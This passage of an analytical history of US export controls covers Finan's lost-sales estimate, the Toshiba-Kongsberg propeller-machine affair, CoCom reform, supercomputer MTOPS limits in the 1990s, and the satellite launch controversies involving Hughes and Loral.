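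Finan applied the 10% rate to individually licensed exports to CoCom countries. For other Western countries, he raised it by up to about a quarter, using scores based on interviews. He judged the rate to be half as high for sales under bulk licences, which covered many shipments to approved customers. For goods that needed no application, he judged it to be a tenth as high, because he thought some customers avoided American suppliers altogether.

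| Sales affected | Value of trade | Assumed loss | Lost sales in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licences, Western buyers | $33 billion | 10% to 13% | $3.8 billion |
| Bulk licences, Western buyers | $26 billion | Half the individual rate | $1.5 billion |
| No application needed, Western buyers | $62 billion | A tenth of the individual rate | $0.6 billion |
| No application needed, Soviet bloc buyers | $14.4 billion, sold by Western Europe and Japan | 10% | $1.4 billion |

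Finan calculated the Soviet bloc figure differently. He assumed that without the controls American firms would have won about 10% of the bloc's purchases, half their share of world trade in manufactures. He counted only goods that needed no licence, arguing that restrictions on spare parts and servicing put buyers off. His estimate for licensed goods was just $0.1 billion.

Lost sales therefore came to $7.3 billion. Finan added four items of about $0.5 billion each, for a total of $9.3 billion: paperwork, research that firms would have paid for out of the lost revenue, sales that the government had refused to license, and lost profits. He estimated the jobs lost by multiplying the $7.3 billion by 25,800 jobs per $1 billion of exports, which gives 188,340.

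The total is less reliable than its decimal point suggests. It counts some losses twice, because research and profits would have come partly out of revenue that Finan had already included. The employment figure measures how many jobs a given value of exports supports, but some of those workers would have found other work. The 10% rate comes from one small industry over about 18 months, and buyers may have rushed orders while the rules were loose, which would exaggerate the later fall. On the other hand, Finan left out customers lost for good, foreign manufacturers that stopped using American parts, and small firms that never tried to export. A loss of several billion dollars a year is plausible, but the data do not support a more precise estimate.

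Finan also compared the American system with one in which every CoCom country applied the same controls. His figure is therefore an estimate of what it cost the United States to be stricter than its allies, and is of little use for estimating the cost of having controls at all. Washington could have removed most of the cost of being stricter by loosening its own rules or persuading the allies to tighten theirs.

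The panel stated that it had not based its recommendations on the estimate, but newspapers led with it. *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*, in The Christian Science Monitor, described the whole $9.3 billion as sales lost by technology firms. A year later the Wall Street Journal put the Academy's figure at up to $11 billion.

### The Pentagon's reply

Richard Perle, the Assistant Secretary of Defense whose office oversaw export controls, called the conclusion about economic losses "complete rubbish". He described the panel in the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* as "largely interested parties" commenting on policy that affected their finances. When told that his department had helped fund the study, he replied that the money came from a branch whose former head had opposed him on export controls.

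Perle was right that companies were heavily represented on the panel. But the charge was harder to make against Inman. Although he ran a company by 1987, in 1982 he had released the CIA report on Soviet acquisitions that started the move towards stricter controls. Perle's office also had a stake, since the panel proposed taking away much of its power over licences.

The Pentagon's estimate of the benefits of controls was no more reliable than Finan's estimate of the costs. In 1985 a study for the Defense Department examined 79 rejected applications to export advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. It concluded that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years, and would have cost the United States and its allies slightly more in extra defence spending. Nobody checked whether the Soviet Union could have obtained the technology elsewhere,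 or could have used it. The Academy panel asked for the supporting data but never received them. It also found nothing in the study's text to support a much larger figure of $20 billion to $50 billion a year. *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* (Lichenstein, 1987), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, repeated that larger figure.

Lichenstein also argued that the government had refused licences for less than 0.03% of American exports in 1984. This addresses only a small part of the industry's case, because most of the loss in Finan's estimate came from customers who tired of delays or preferred a supplier whose government would not interfere.

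For a few months policy moved in the industry's favor. Reagan ordered a review of controls in January 1987, and Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige promised faster licensing. In March Commerce lifted controls on a type of saw for cutting silicon wafers, the first product it had released because of foreign availability. The Academy report probably helped officials who already wanted change, above all in the Commerce Department. Hirsch calls the report the catalyst, but CoCom had agreed to release the saws in December 1986, and the administration was already looking for ways to improve American competitiveness.

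### What Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg sold

In the month the Academy published its report, American officials told a CoCom meeting in Paris that they had evidence of a serious breach. It began in 1980, when a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. The Soviet buyers wanted machines that could cut the complicated curves of quiet propellers for ships (Wrubel, 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*). Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba, agreed to supply four large milling machines. Kongsberg Trade, part of a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied their computer controls.

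CoCom's rules prohibited the sale. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg deceived their own governments with licence applications that described simpler equipment for a civilian plant in Leningrad. The makers of the ball-bearing grinders licensed in 1972, by contrast, had argued their case openly. The order was worth $17 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, and the machines left Japan in 1983. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four smaller milling machines for $10.7 million, again under a false description but without Kongsberg's help.

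Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which issued the licences, did not question either shipment. A former Wako Koeki employee eventually reported the sales. When MITI investigated in 1986, Toshiba Machine's staff lied and destroyed documents. The United States raised the matter with Tokyo for the second time that December, and the Japanese government rejected the complaint using information from Toshiba. Japan admitted the violation only after the American press reported the story and police raided the company's offices.

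### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

Navies find submarines largely by listening for them, and the propeller is one of the main sources of noise. A Pentagon official estimated that the sale had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development and that restoring the American advantage would cost $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years. Senator Jesse Helms told colleagues that NATO could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away but now only from ten.

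Japanese officials disputed the damage, and the dates support some of their doubts. Soviet yards launched the first submarines of the Mike and Sierra classes in 1983 and the first of the Akula class in 1984. American reports described these classes as 100 times quieter than older Soviet boats, but the designers must have settled most of the quieting measures before any of the Japanese machines could have cut a propeller. American officials also came to believe that the Soviet Union used the large machines for aircraft carriers and the smaller ones, which it bought in 1984, for submarines. If so, the machines had even less time to influence the new designs.

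The Soviet navy also had help from John Walker, an American sailor who spied for Moscow. He had revealed that the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise, which gave Soviet engineers a reason to make quieter propellers, whatever tools they used. Toshiba Machine employees who visited the Leningrad factory said they had seen a French machine there milling a twisted propeller of the kind suited to quiet submarines. The employees had a motive to say that others were cheating too, but if they were right, the Soviet Union already had some of the capability it was buying from Japan.

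A shipyard can fit a better propeller to a finished submarine, so the machines may still have helped make the Soviet fleet quieter sooner. But the public evidence does not show that they caused most of the improvement, or $30 billion of damage. The Pentagon was also not a neutral judge of that damage. In *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer who worked on the affair recalled that many Defense officials used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for sharp increases in submarine spending.

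### The fight over sanctions

Congress was already angry about the trade deficit with Japan. In June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports of Toshiba and Kongsberg products for two to five years. It rejected a permanent ban by 78 to 19. The temporary ban included an exception that let the US Navy keep buying Kongsberg's Penguin missiles.

Toshiba's chairman and president resigned on 1 July. At first the company told reporters that a ban would affect few, if any, of its American operations. By the end of the summer it was saying the ban would wipe them out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*. Toshiba employed about 4,100 people in the United States and had sold $2.6 billion of goods there in 1986, just over a tenth of its worldwide revenue.

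Toshiba's American customers had as much to lose. Apple bought its laser printers from a Toshiba subsidiary, and the printer manufacturer Dataproducts said it would have no laser printer to sell without Toshiba's parts. IBM, Honeywell, Xerox and AT&T also lobbied against the ban. Some other companies kept quiet because they did not want competitors to know how much they depended on Toshiba. Toshiba had estimated that a ban could affect up to 100,000 workers at the wholesalers and retailers that handled its products, but distributors later told Senator Jake Garn, the ban's main sponsor, that 100,000 jobs would be lost.

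The filings that agents of foreign companies must make to the Justice Department show part of what Toshiba spent. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Corp. Paid Lobbyists Millions to Soften Sanctions* found that the company had paid the law firm Mudge Rose $4.3 million for a year's work and three other Washington firms $261,000. The filings did not yet include the latest fees, and they left out the firms working for Toshiba's American subsidiary because those firms did not have to register. Senator John Heinz, another sponsor of the sanctions, estimated the total at more than $9 million. David Houlihan, who directed the campaign at Mudge Rose, said most of the firm's fee had paid for an investigation of the sale and a plan to prevent another.

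Mudge Rose was both investigating Toshiba and lobbying for it, and its investigation was part of the company's defence. It concluded that the parent company had known nothing of its subsidiary's sales, which was the main argument against punishing the whole group. In August 1987 the CIA told White House and State Department officials that it had strong but inconclusive evidence linking Toshiba Corporation itself to sales of microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The Defense Intelligence Agency had reached the same view. Toshiba and the Japanese government denied it, and General Colin Powell left one briefing unconvinced and worried that the case was thin. The evidence concerned other sales, so it did not show that the parent company knew about the milling machines.

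The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions throughout. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), officials argued that punishing allied companies would make their governments less willing to cooperate on controls, just as those governments were making the changes Washington wanted. Norway had closed Kongsberg Trade and drafted a stricter law. Japan had barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, raised its maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five, and increased its export-control examiners from 12 to 63.

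Congress passed the trade bill in August 1988 with much narrower penalties. It banned imports only from the two companies that had made the sale, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trade. It also restricted the rest of the Toshiba group's sales to the US government for three years. Those sales were worth about $100 million a year, and exemptions were likely to preserve most of them. Heinz complained that "up to a point crime does pay".

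The lobbying probably saved Toshiba far more than it cost, but the company needed help from American manufacturers. As a foreign company that had embarrassed its own government, Toshiba had little standing in Congress, while the manufacturers could point to their own factories and workers. Toshiba's compliance plan, which Mudge Rose helped to design, also helped the administration argue that the problem was being fixed. Stephen Bryen, a senior Pentagon official, denied that business interests had influenced the administration, which also had diplomatic reasons for its position. Still, Hirsch reported that the administration's opposition hardened once officials understood how much the American electronics industry relied on Toshiba.

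### The CoCom agreement of January 1988

While Congress was still debating the bill, CoCom's members met at Versailles in January 1988 and agreed in general terms to an American plan. Lachica and Browning (1988) reported in *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* that members would control fewer goods and police the remaining ones harder. They would lift controls on some less advanced computers, and the United States had already indicated that it would let the Soviet Union buy most 16-bit machines, such as the IBM PC XT. In return for the shorter list, each government would stiffen its penalties, hire more inspectors, share intelligence on suspicious traders and press countries outside CoCom to cooperate.

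The plan closely resembled what the Academy panel had proposed a year earlier, and the Toshiba affair made it easier to achieve. European governments had often resisted controls by arguing that Japan would sell the goods anyway, but they could no longer say this now that Japan was eager to show it had reformed. American and allied officials also hoped that tougher enforcement would persuade Congress to drop the sanctions, which gave Japan and Norway another reason to agree.

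American exporters expected to benefit. The United States had issued 104,000 licences in 1987, and the changes could eventually eliminate about 36,000 a year for sales to CoCom countries and another 10,000 for sales to trusted countries outside CoCom. Each licence eliminated would save a typical exporter up to three weeks. The Pentagon was less enthusiastic, and Bryen warned that relying more on the allies would mean giving up American leadership. The agreement still depended on each member to enforce it under its own laws, just as CoCom's rules had depended on Japan when MITI approved Toshiba Machine's exports.

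## Supercomputers in the 1990s

CoCom's members agreed in January 1988 to control fewer goods, and the end of the Cold War let them go further. They cut their list of dual-use goods by a third in 1990 and halved what remained in May 1991, according to Tech Monitor. Western firms could then sell the Soviet Union personal computers, workstations and minicomputers without a licence.

Supercomputers stayed under export controls, and American computer makers spent the next decade asking Washington, largely with success, to raise the performance limit that defined a supercomputer. By 2002 most buyers in Russia and China could order, without a licence, a machine almost 1,000 times as powerful as the weakest one classed as a supercomputer in 1992.

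### What MTOPS measured

American officials rated computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) cautions that this measure of raw speed did not show how well a given machine would handle a given task. The rating depended mostly on the processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), specialists who met in December 1997 found that the real performance of delivered machines could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

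In 1992 the Commerce Department defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 MTOPS. Erik Wemple recalled in Washington Monthly that when President Clinton took office in January 1993, exporters needed a licence for even ordinary computers if they exceeded 12.5 MTOPS, roughly the speed of a personal computer with Intel's 486 chip. By that summer manufacturers were preparing to mass-produce computers that ran at about 200 MTOPS. Officials raised the limit to 67 in August and discussed raising it to 110.

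### The easing of 1994 and the end of CoCom

In 1989 the chief executives of the computer makers formed the Computer Systems Policy Project to take common positions on trade. Its *CSPP Trade/Technology Nexus Report* lists the heads of IBM, Apple, Cray Research and Silicon Graphics among the members. Clinton promised during the 1992 campaign to ease the computer makers' licensing burden, and Californian technology firms gave him significant support (Johnston, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, 1998).

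In September 1993 the White House announced a limit of 500 MTOPS for ordinary computers and redefined supercomputers as machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more. The news report *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* described weeks of organised lobbying beforehand. "Everyone was in there," said Kenneth Brody, the official who ran the panel that wrote the policy. New chips had made some increase necessary, but 500 was more than four times the level officials had been discussing a few weeks earlier. Lobbying probably explains part of the difference. William Perry, who became Defense Secretary in 1994, also favoured looser controls, which angered many Pentagon staff.

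The supercomputer definition that took effect in 1994 started at 1,500 MTOPS rather than 2,000. Johnston attributes the lower threshold to objections from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, instead point to Japan, the other main producer. Japan had coordinated its supercomputer controls with the United States since 1984 and protested that Washington had acted alone.

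CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members could no longer agree on which countries the controls should cover. The United States then dropped many limits on selling computers and telecommunications equipment to civilian buyers in China and the former Soviet bloc. AT&T told the Los Angeles Times that the change would help it win $500 million of prospective sales (*High-Tech Firms Applaud Easing of Limits on Exports*). International Imaging Systems, a small Californian company, expected less paperwork on about 40% of its $12 million annual sales, but it still needed a licence for a flood-control system it had just sold to China's air force.

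In July 1996, 33 states replaced CoCom with the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which they exchange information about exports of arms and dual-use goods. It is much weaker than CoCom because each government makes its own licensing decisions. No member can veto another's sale, and a member may approve a sale that another has just refused. American firms could therefore argue more plausibly that if the U.S. government refused a license, a foreign competitor would simply get the order.

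### Four tiers of countries

In October 1995 Clinton announced a second large easing. In the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton to Ease Export Rules on Computers*, White House Press Secretary Mike McCurry had explained the idea by saying that "London is not like dealing with Baghdad". The new rules took effect in January 1996 and divided the world into four tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Licence required |
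|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada | No |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland and Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including Russia, China, India and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Almost always, and officials normally refused it |

For sales to tier 3, the exporter now had to judge whether the buyer was civilian or military. The exporter wanted the sale and often lacked information that only the government had, especially about China. Commerce approved 395 computer export licences in fiscal 1995 but only 42 in fiscal 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American firms exported 3,967 computers above 2,000 MTOPS, 220 of them to tier 3.

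The administration justified the new limits with *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned from Seymour Goodman and two colleagues at Stanford University. The team gathered market information from computer companies and concluded that governments could no longer control the spread of American machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and that by 1997 they would be unable to control machines of up to 7,000. The team also found that many American military programs ran on machines of about 7,000 MTOPS or more than 10,000, so a limit of 7,000 would still cover some important uses.

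GAO found little evidence behind these figures. The study team assumed that a computer became uncontrollable after two years on open sale, but did not estimate what tracking it would cost. The team had also agreed to assess how countries of concern could use such machines for military purposes, but did not because the government had not collected the data. Officials could not explain why they set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when the study put the lowest controllable level at at least twice that. The National Security Council refused to show GAO its analyses, so officials may have had better reasons than GAO could discover.

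The limits continued to rise, as figures from GAO and McLoughlin and Fergusson show:

| Announced | What the limit governed | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Definition of a supercomputer | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | Definition of a supercomputer | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | Unlicensed sales to tier 3 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | Unlicensed sales to tier 3 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
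| February 2000 | Unlicensed sales to tier 3 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | Unlicensed sales to tier 3 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | Unlicensed sales to tier 3 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | Unlicensed sales to tier 3 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

### How a business server overtook the limit

A server with four Intel processors, a type common in banks and telephone companies, shows why a fixed limit could not last. The ratings come from *Prepared Testimony of Dan Hoydysh* (Hoydysh, 2000), which the Unisys executive gave to a Senate committee on behalf of the industry.

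In May 2000 a widely sold Intel chip, the 550 MHz Pentium III Xeon, ran at about 1,300 MTOPS. A server with four of them reached 4,600 MTOPS, below the limit of 7,000 that the administration had set in 1996 for civilian buyers in tier 3. A 750 MHz version of the chip, due shortly, would raise the same server to 6,250. Four of Intel's next chip, the Itanium, would raise it to just under 24,000, above both the 1996 limit and the limit of 20,000 that Clinton had announced in February. Market researchers expected firms to sell over 500,000 computers with room for four processors that year.

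The trend was real, but when the administration set the threshold at 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, it relied on companies' projections of what they would sell over the next six months. GAO later reviewed the increase to 190,000 MTOPS and found that officials had relied too heavily on evidence from computer industry associations, according to IT World Canada.

### American computers in weapons laboratories

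In late 1996 the administration refused to let Hewlett-Packard and IBM sell powerful computers to Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories. The following February, Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the ministry had bought American machines anyway. Silicon Graphics had sold several, reportedly rated at about 4,500 MTOPS, to Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons design laboratory. The company had not applied for a licence, which was required for sales to military buyers above 2,000 MTOPS.

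Edward McCracken, the head of Silicon Graphics, who had raised the industry's needs at a luncheon around the time of the 1993 easing, said the Russians had described the purchase as being for environmental science. He admitted "serious judgmental errors" but said the company had not recognised the buyer's official name. That was a weak excuse, because the Commerce Department's 1995 directory for exporters listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility, and the institute's own website mentioned nuclear explosives.

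Another Russian weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, obtained 16 IBM computers. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to breaking export laws and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved the machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town. American officials also traced a Sun Microsystems computer to a military research institute in Changsha, China. A Hong Kong distributor had sold it without a licence, and China returned it in November 1997.

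### Congress imposes a notice rule

Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, and its senior Democrat, Ronald Dellums, responded with an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would require exporters to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If a reviewing department objected within ten days, the firm would need a licence. Officials would also have to visit the computers after delivery, and the President would have to give Congress 180 days' notice before raising the 2,000 MTOPS threshold.

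The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, campaigned against the amendment. In the group's *Don't Turn Back the Clock on Computer Exports* (1997), its president, Ed Black, argued that the amendment would hurt American firms without slowing foreign ones, and that it made "no sense to change a law just because it has been violated". The Chelyabinsk sale had indeed required a licence under the existing law, but that law left the seller to decide whether the buyer was military, a weakness the amendment addressed. The White House threatened a veto, then withdrew the threat, and Clinton signed the bill in November 1997.

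The rule blocked few sales. By August 1999 the government had approved 4,092 computers for sensitive countries, including 1,924 for China, and had required a licence for only 141, according to GAO's *Computer Export Controls*. The long wait for a higher limit caused more trouble. In autumn 1999 Apple's new G4 personal computer exceeded the 2,000 level, and Hoydysh told the Senate that there were more than 50 countries where Apple could not sell it until the increase announced in July took effect in January. The law did allow those sales to civilian buyers, but Apple would have had to file a notice and wait ten days for each computer, which was hardly practical.

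### The computer makers' coalition

In 1998 about a dozen companies and trade groups formed the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, whose members came to include Apple, Dell, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Sun. *A Clash Over Export Curbs* (Stone, 1999) reported that the coalition raised its lobbying budget by about half, to $1.5 million, for 1999.

On 8 January 1999 about a dozen chief executives visited Washington to lobby for looser export controls. The timing was bad, because days earlier a House inquiry under Christopher Cox had criticised satellite companies for helping China. Commerce Secretary William Daley, often an ally, told the executives to work out a response to the inquiry first. David Dreier, whom they met at lunch, was more sympathetic. He was the new chairman of the House Rules Committee, and his Californian district was home to many technology businesses.

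In the summer of 1999, the industry asked for a sixfold increase in the export limits, according to RFE/RL. The changes the Clinton administration announced that July less than doubled the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 countries and about tripled it for military buyers. The administration had delayed the changes for months to avoid partisan attacks, the Arms Control Association reported.

A year later the industry did better. In June 2000 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Unisys and NCR went to the White House to ask for a threshold of 27,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of National Affairs' *Computer CEOs Encouraged by Meeting At White House on Easing Export Controls* (2000). In August Clinton announced 28,000. In January the administration had removed most controls on common encryption software, which the industry had also long requested.

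Congress also loosened its own rule. Dreier led an amendment to cut the waiting period from 180 days to 60, and the House passed it by 415 votes to 8 in May 2000. The executives' lunch with Dreier may have helped, but the wide margin suggests that most members already thought the old period was too long. Spence, who had written the original rule, supported the change, and it became law that October. On 20 March 2001 the notice threshold rose to 85,000 MTOPS, a level at which exporters needed a licence anyway, so the separate notices stopped. The notice requirement stayed in the statute, and in 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing it.

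### Were the limits unenforceable?

The coalition made two arguments against the limits. One was the familiar claim of foreign availability. GAO tested it in 1998 and found that American subsidiaries dominated the market abroad. Japan and Germany had their own controls on computers above 2,000 MTOPS. China's best confirmed machines ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, and both countries built them with American technology. GAO recorded in a companion report of the same title and date that American exporters could not name a tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign supplier. This is strong evidence because the exporters had a clear incentive to report such losses.

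Commerce answered that foreign availability was an outdated "Cold War concept" and that officials should consider how widely a product had spread worldwide, whoever made it. GAO pointed out that the department had described setting limits above foreign availability as the key to effective controls in its own annual report that March. By 2000, Hoydysh could list French, German and Japanese firms preparing to sell Itanium servers, which strengthened the argument based on foreign availability, although those servers would use an American chip.

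The industry also argued that a buyer could link many cheap computers into a cluster and divide a large calculation among them, and the evidence supported this. In May 1999 a Commerce advisory committee, which included company representatives, reported that clusters of ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and did not sell computers, confirmed the figure in February 2000. Its analysts warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". GAO then judged the system of controlling individual machines ineffective.

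Officials at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. This work might deter a small company, but a state weapons laboratory could assign more staff to it, and the Los Alamos officials believed that China and India had the necessary expertise. The limits were therefore least effective against some of the buyers of greatest concern.

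This evidence came too late to justify the easing of 1995. It also showed only that the limits no longer worked, and the administration still had to consider what a rival might do with the extra computing power. The law required the President to assess every military use of computers up to each new limit. A 1998 study by Goodman and colleagues, again for Commerce and Defense, had identified 172 such uses on computers up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's August 2000 report covered 22.

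GAO asked for a panel of experts to look for better controls, and for the Defense Department to work out what countermeasures the United States might need. Commerce and Defense replied that they were already studying similar questions, but gave GAO no evidence of it. Some engineers suggested counting processors, or rating each machine at the highest speed to which its owner could upgrade it. Neither method would have stopped buyers from linking several machines into a cluster. In April 2006 Commerce replaced MTOPS with a new performance formula. By then the control affected very little trade. Commerce had approved just 13 computer licences in fiscal 2005, worth about $4.4 million.

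### What is known of military use

The best public evidence concerns nuclear weapons. In June 1998 the Energy Department concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, because simulations could partly replace explosions. The quality of a simulation depends on data from past tests, so India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their tests that May. Russia had less to gain because it had tested so often, and a country building its first simple bomb needed only personal computers.

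For other weapons, officials could not tell GAO how particular countries would use the machines. Computer speed was not the main obstacle for every weapons project. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter with a 958 MTOPS Cray, less than half the 1996 limit for military buyers in tier 3. Inspections revealed little about how buyers used the computers. China allowed no inspections until 1998, and inspectors elsewhere could confirm that a computer was in the right building but not what it was calculating.

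Cray's attempt to sell a supercomputer to India shows how hard it is to judge the effect of refusing an export. The company applied for a licence in 1990, and the deal collapsed in 1993 after years of review. By then India had built its own supercomputer and begun to market it in competition with Cray. Industry lobbyists called the case a horror story. Supporters of the controls replied that the delay had held back India's secret nuclear weapons work, and that India would not have needed to build a machine if it could have bought an equivalent elsewhere. Neither side could show how much the Cray machine would have changed India's weapons.

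## Communications satellites and Chinese rockets, 1988 to 2014

In the 1990s, while computer makers won higher performance thresholds, satellite makers won looser licensing. They lost it after a scandal, and from 1999 they faced stricter rules than the ones they had lobbied against.

A satellite built in California and launched from China counts as an export to China, even if its owner is Australian and it spends only a short time there. China's Long March rockets also share much of their technology with its nuclear missiles.

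### Why American companies wanted Chinese launches

Until 1986 the US government made American companies launch commercial satellites on the Space Shuttle, which badly weakened the private rocket industry. In January of that year the shuttle Challenger exploded, and within months so did a European Ariane rocket. Demand for television and telephone satellites was about to rise sharply, and China had just begun to offer launches at much lower prices. *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (Lamb 2005) describes how satellite manufacturers lobbied for more freedom to launch abroad. In September 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let them use Chinese rockets, in exchange for Chinese assurances about missile sales in the Middle East.

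American rocket companies had the opposite interest. A 1995 agreement gave them some protection by limiting the number of Chinese launches and barring China from charging more than 15% below American prices.

After the Tiananmen Square massacre of June 1989, Congress suspended exports of satellites for launch in China. The President could waive the suspension for a project by reporting to Congress that doing so was "in the national interest". The manufacturer still needed an export licence, which required it to guard the satellite and keep its engineers from helping to improve the rocket. The Congressional Research Service's *China* counts 13 waivers, covering 20 satellite projects, between December 1989 and February 1998. Presidents Bush and Clinton both issued waivers, increasingly for satellites that China would use as well as launch.

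Sanctions over missile sales were a separate obstacle. In August 1993 the Clinton administration sanctioned China for sending missile equipment to Pakistan, which blocked exports of satellites on the munitions list, the State Department's list of military goods. By then the Bush administration had moved about half of all commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's list. Those that exceeded any of nine technical parameters stayed on the munitions list, according to SpaceNews.

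A satellite on the Commerce list escaped this class of sanctions because, as *The China-Technology Transfer Handbook* (1998) explains, Commerce considered any missile-related parts inside it to be inaccessible. Hughes, the largest manufacturer, used this by replacing a satellite called Apstar-2 with a different model and getting a licence from Commerce. Moving all the remaining satellites to the Commerce list would solve the problem permanently.

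### How Hughes made its case

C. Michael Armstrong, who chaired Hughes from 1992 to 1997, described his campaign to senators at a July 1998 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *An Industry View of the Satellite Export Licensing Process* (1999). He said that the sanctions had cost Hughes an order for two satellites for China's banking system, worth about $100 million, and a preliminary agreement that might have brought in over $1 billion. The larger figure is speculative, but both deals went to a competitor, the German company DASA.

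In September 1993 Armstrong wrote to Clinton that the sanctions could cost "thousands of California jobs". In October he told Secretary of State Warren Christopher that Chinese officials would recommit to international missile limits if Washington dropped the sanctions. In November he assured two White House advisers that the Chinese were "committed not to proliferate missile technology". Senator Fred Thompson pointed out at the hearing that the CIA had since named China as the world's greatest proliferator of weapons of mass destruction. Armstrong said the State Department had asked him to talk to the Chinese and had briefed him before and after, but he was carrying messages in a negotiation that would free his own company's products from the sanctions if it succeeded.

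Armstrong raised the issue with Clinton at a televised meeting in Los Angeles that December, then met with the heads of the Defense Department and the CIA and with leading members of both parties. Thirty Californian members of Congress wrote to Christopher in support. Newt Gingrich and Richard Gephardt, senior Republican and Democratic leaders in the House, had already urged Clinton to decontrol all telecommunications equipment for civilian buyers. In 1994 Clinton made Armstrong chairman of the President's Export Council, which advises on trade.

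Despite the campaign, in October 1995 Christopher accepted an interagency committee's advice to keep the more advanced satellites under State's control. Commerce appealed to the President, and in March 1996 Clinton announced that all commercial communications satellites would move to Commerce's list. Christopher later wrote in *Satellite Exports* (1998) that he had agreed because State and Defense could still take an objection as far as the President. GAO reported that manufacturers backed the move because they found Commerce more responsive to business, whereas State could refuse a licence simply by citing national security or foreign policy.

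Commerce had wanted licensing authority over the satellites for years, so Hughes did not start the dispute. But the company had spent more than two years lining up support for Commerce's side, and that probably made it easier for Clinton to set aside the committee's advice.

### The launch-failure reviews

Failed Long March launches destroyed three American-built satellites, two made by Hughes (December 1992 and January 1995) and one by Loral (February 1996). After each failure the manufacturer investigated, and insurers wanted proof that the fault was fixed before covering another launch. The companies therefore had a strong commercial reason to help China's engineers, although their licences prohibited it.

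The 1995 failure destroyed Apstar-2. Hughes believed that the rocket's nose cone was to blame and wanted to convince the Chinese. Commerce officials told the company in March that the State Department controlled any data that could improve the rocket. Hughes went back to Commerce anyway. A licensing officer there approved the release of Hughes's findings, wrongly assuming that the nose cone was part of the satellite, and nobody at Hughes corrected him.

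The 1996 rocket crashed into a village near the launch site. Insurers rejected the first Chinese explanation, and a Loral executive agreed to chair an independent review that included engineers from Hughes and several European companies. Stephen Bryen, the former Pentagon official who had been prominent in the Toshiba affair, sat on Loral's security committee and advised the company to get the State Department's approval before sending the Chinese any comments. On 7 May a Loral employee faxed them the draft report without that approval. Three days later the company's lawyer tried to stop the report's distribution, not knowing that it had already been sent.

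Loral maintained in 1998 that the Chinese alone had found the cause. But Lamb reports that Chinese tests in the summer of 1996 traced the fault to a different part of the guidance system from the one the Chinese had first blamed, and confirmed a possibility the review had raised.

### What the Cox committee concluded

The New York Times reported in April 1998 that the Justice Department was investigating both companies, and that Clinton had waived sanctions for another Loral satellite that February although prosecutors had warned that this could hurt their case. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, was the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Was Warned Against China Launch* quotes a letter in which a Loral vice president said that Schwartz had meant to raise the waiver at a dinner but "missed you in the crowd". The Justice Department's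 campaign finance task force reportedly found no evidence that Schwartz had corruptly influenced the decision.

In June the House voted 409 to 10 to set up a select committee of five Republicans and four Democrats under Christopher Cox. Its unanimous report, released in declassified form in May 1999, concluded that Hughes and Loral had broken the law by giving China technical help without State Department licences. The committee said this help had made Chinese rockets more reliable and would be useful for future missiles. It cleared Motorola of a separate charge that it had helped China design a device for releasing several satellites from one rocket.

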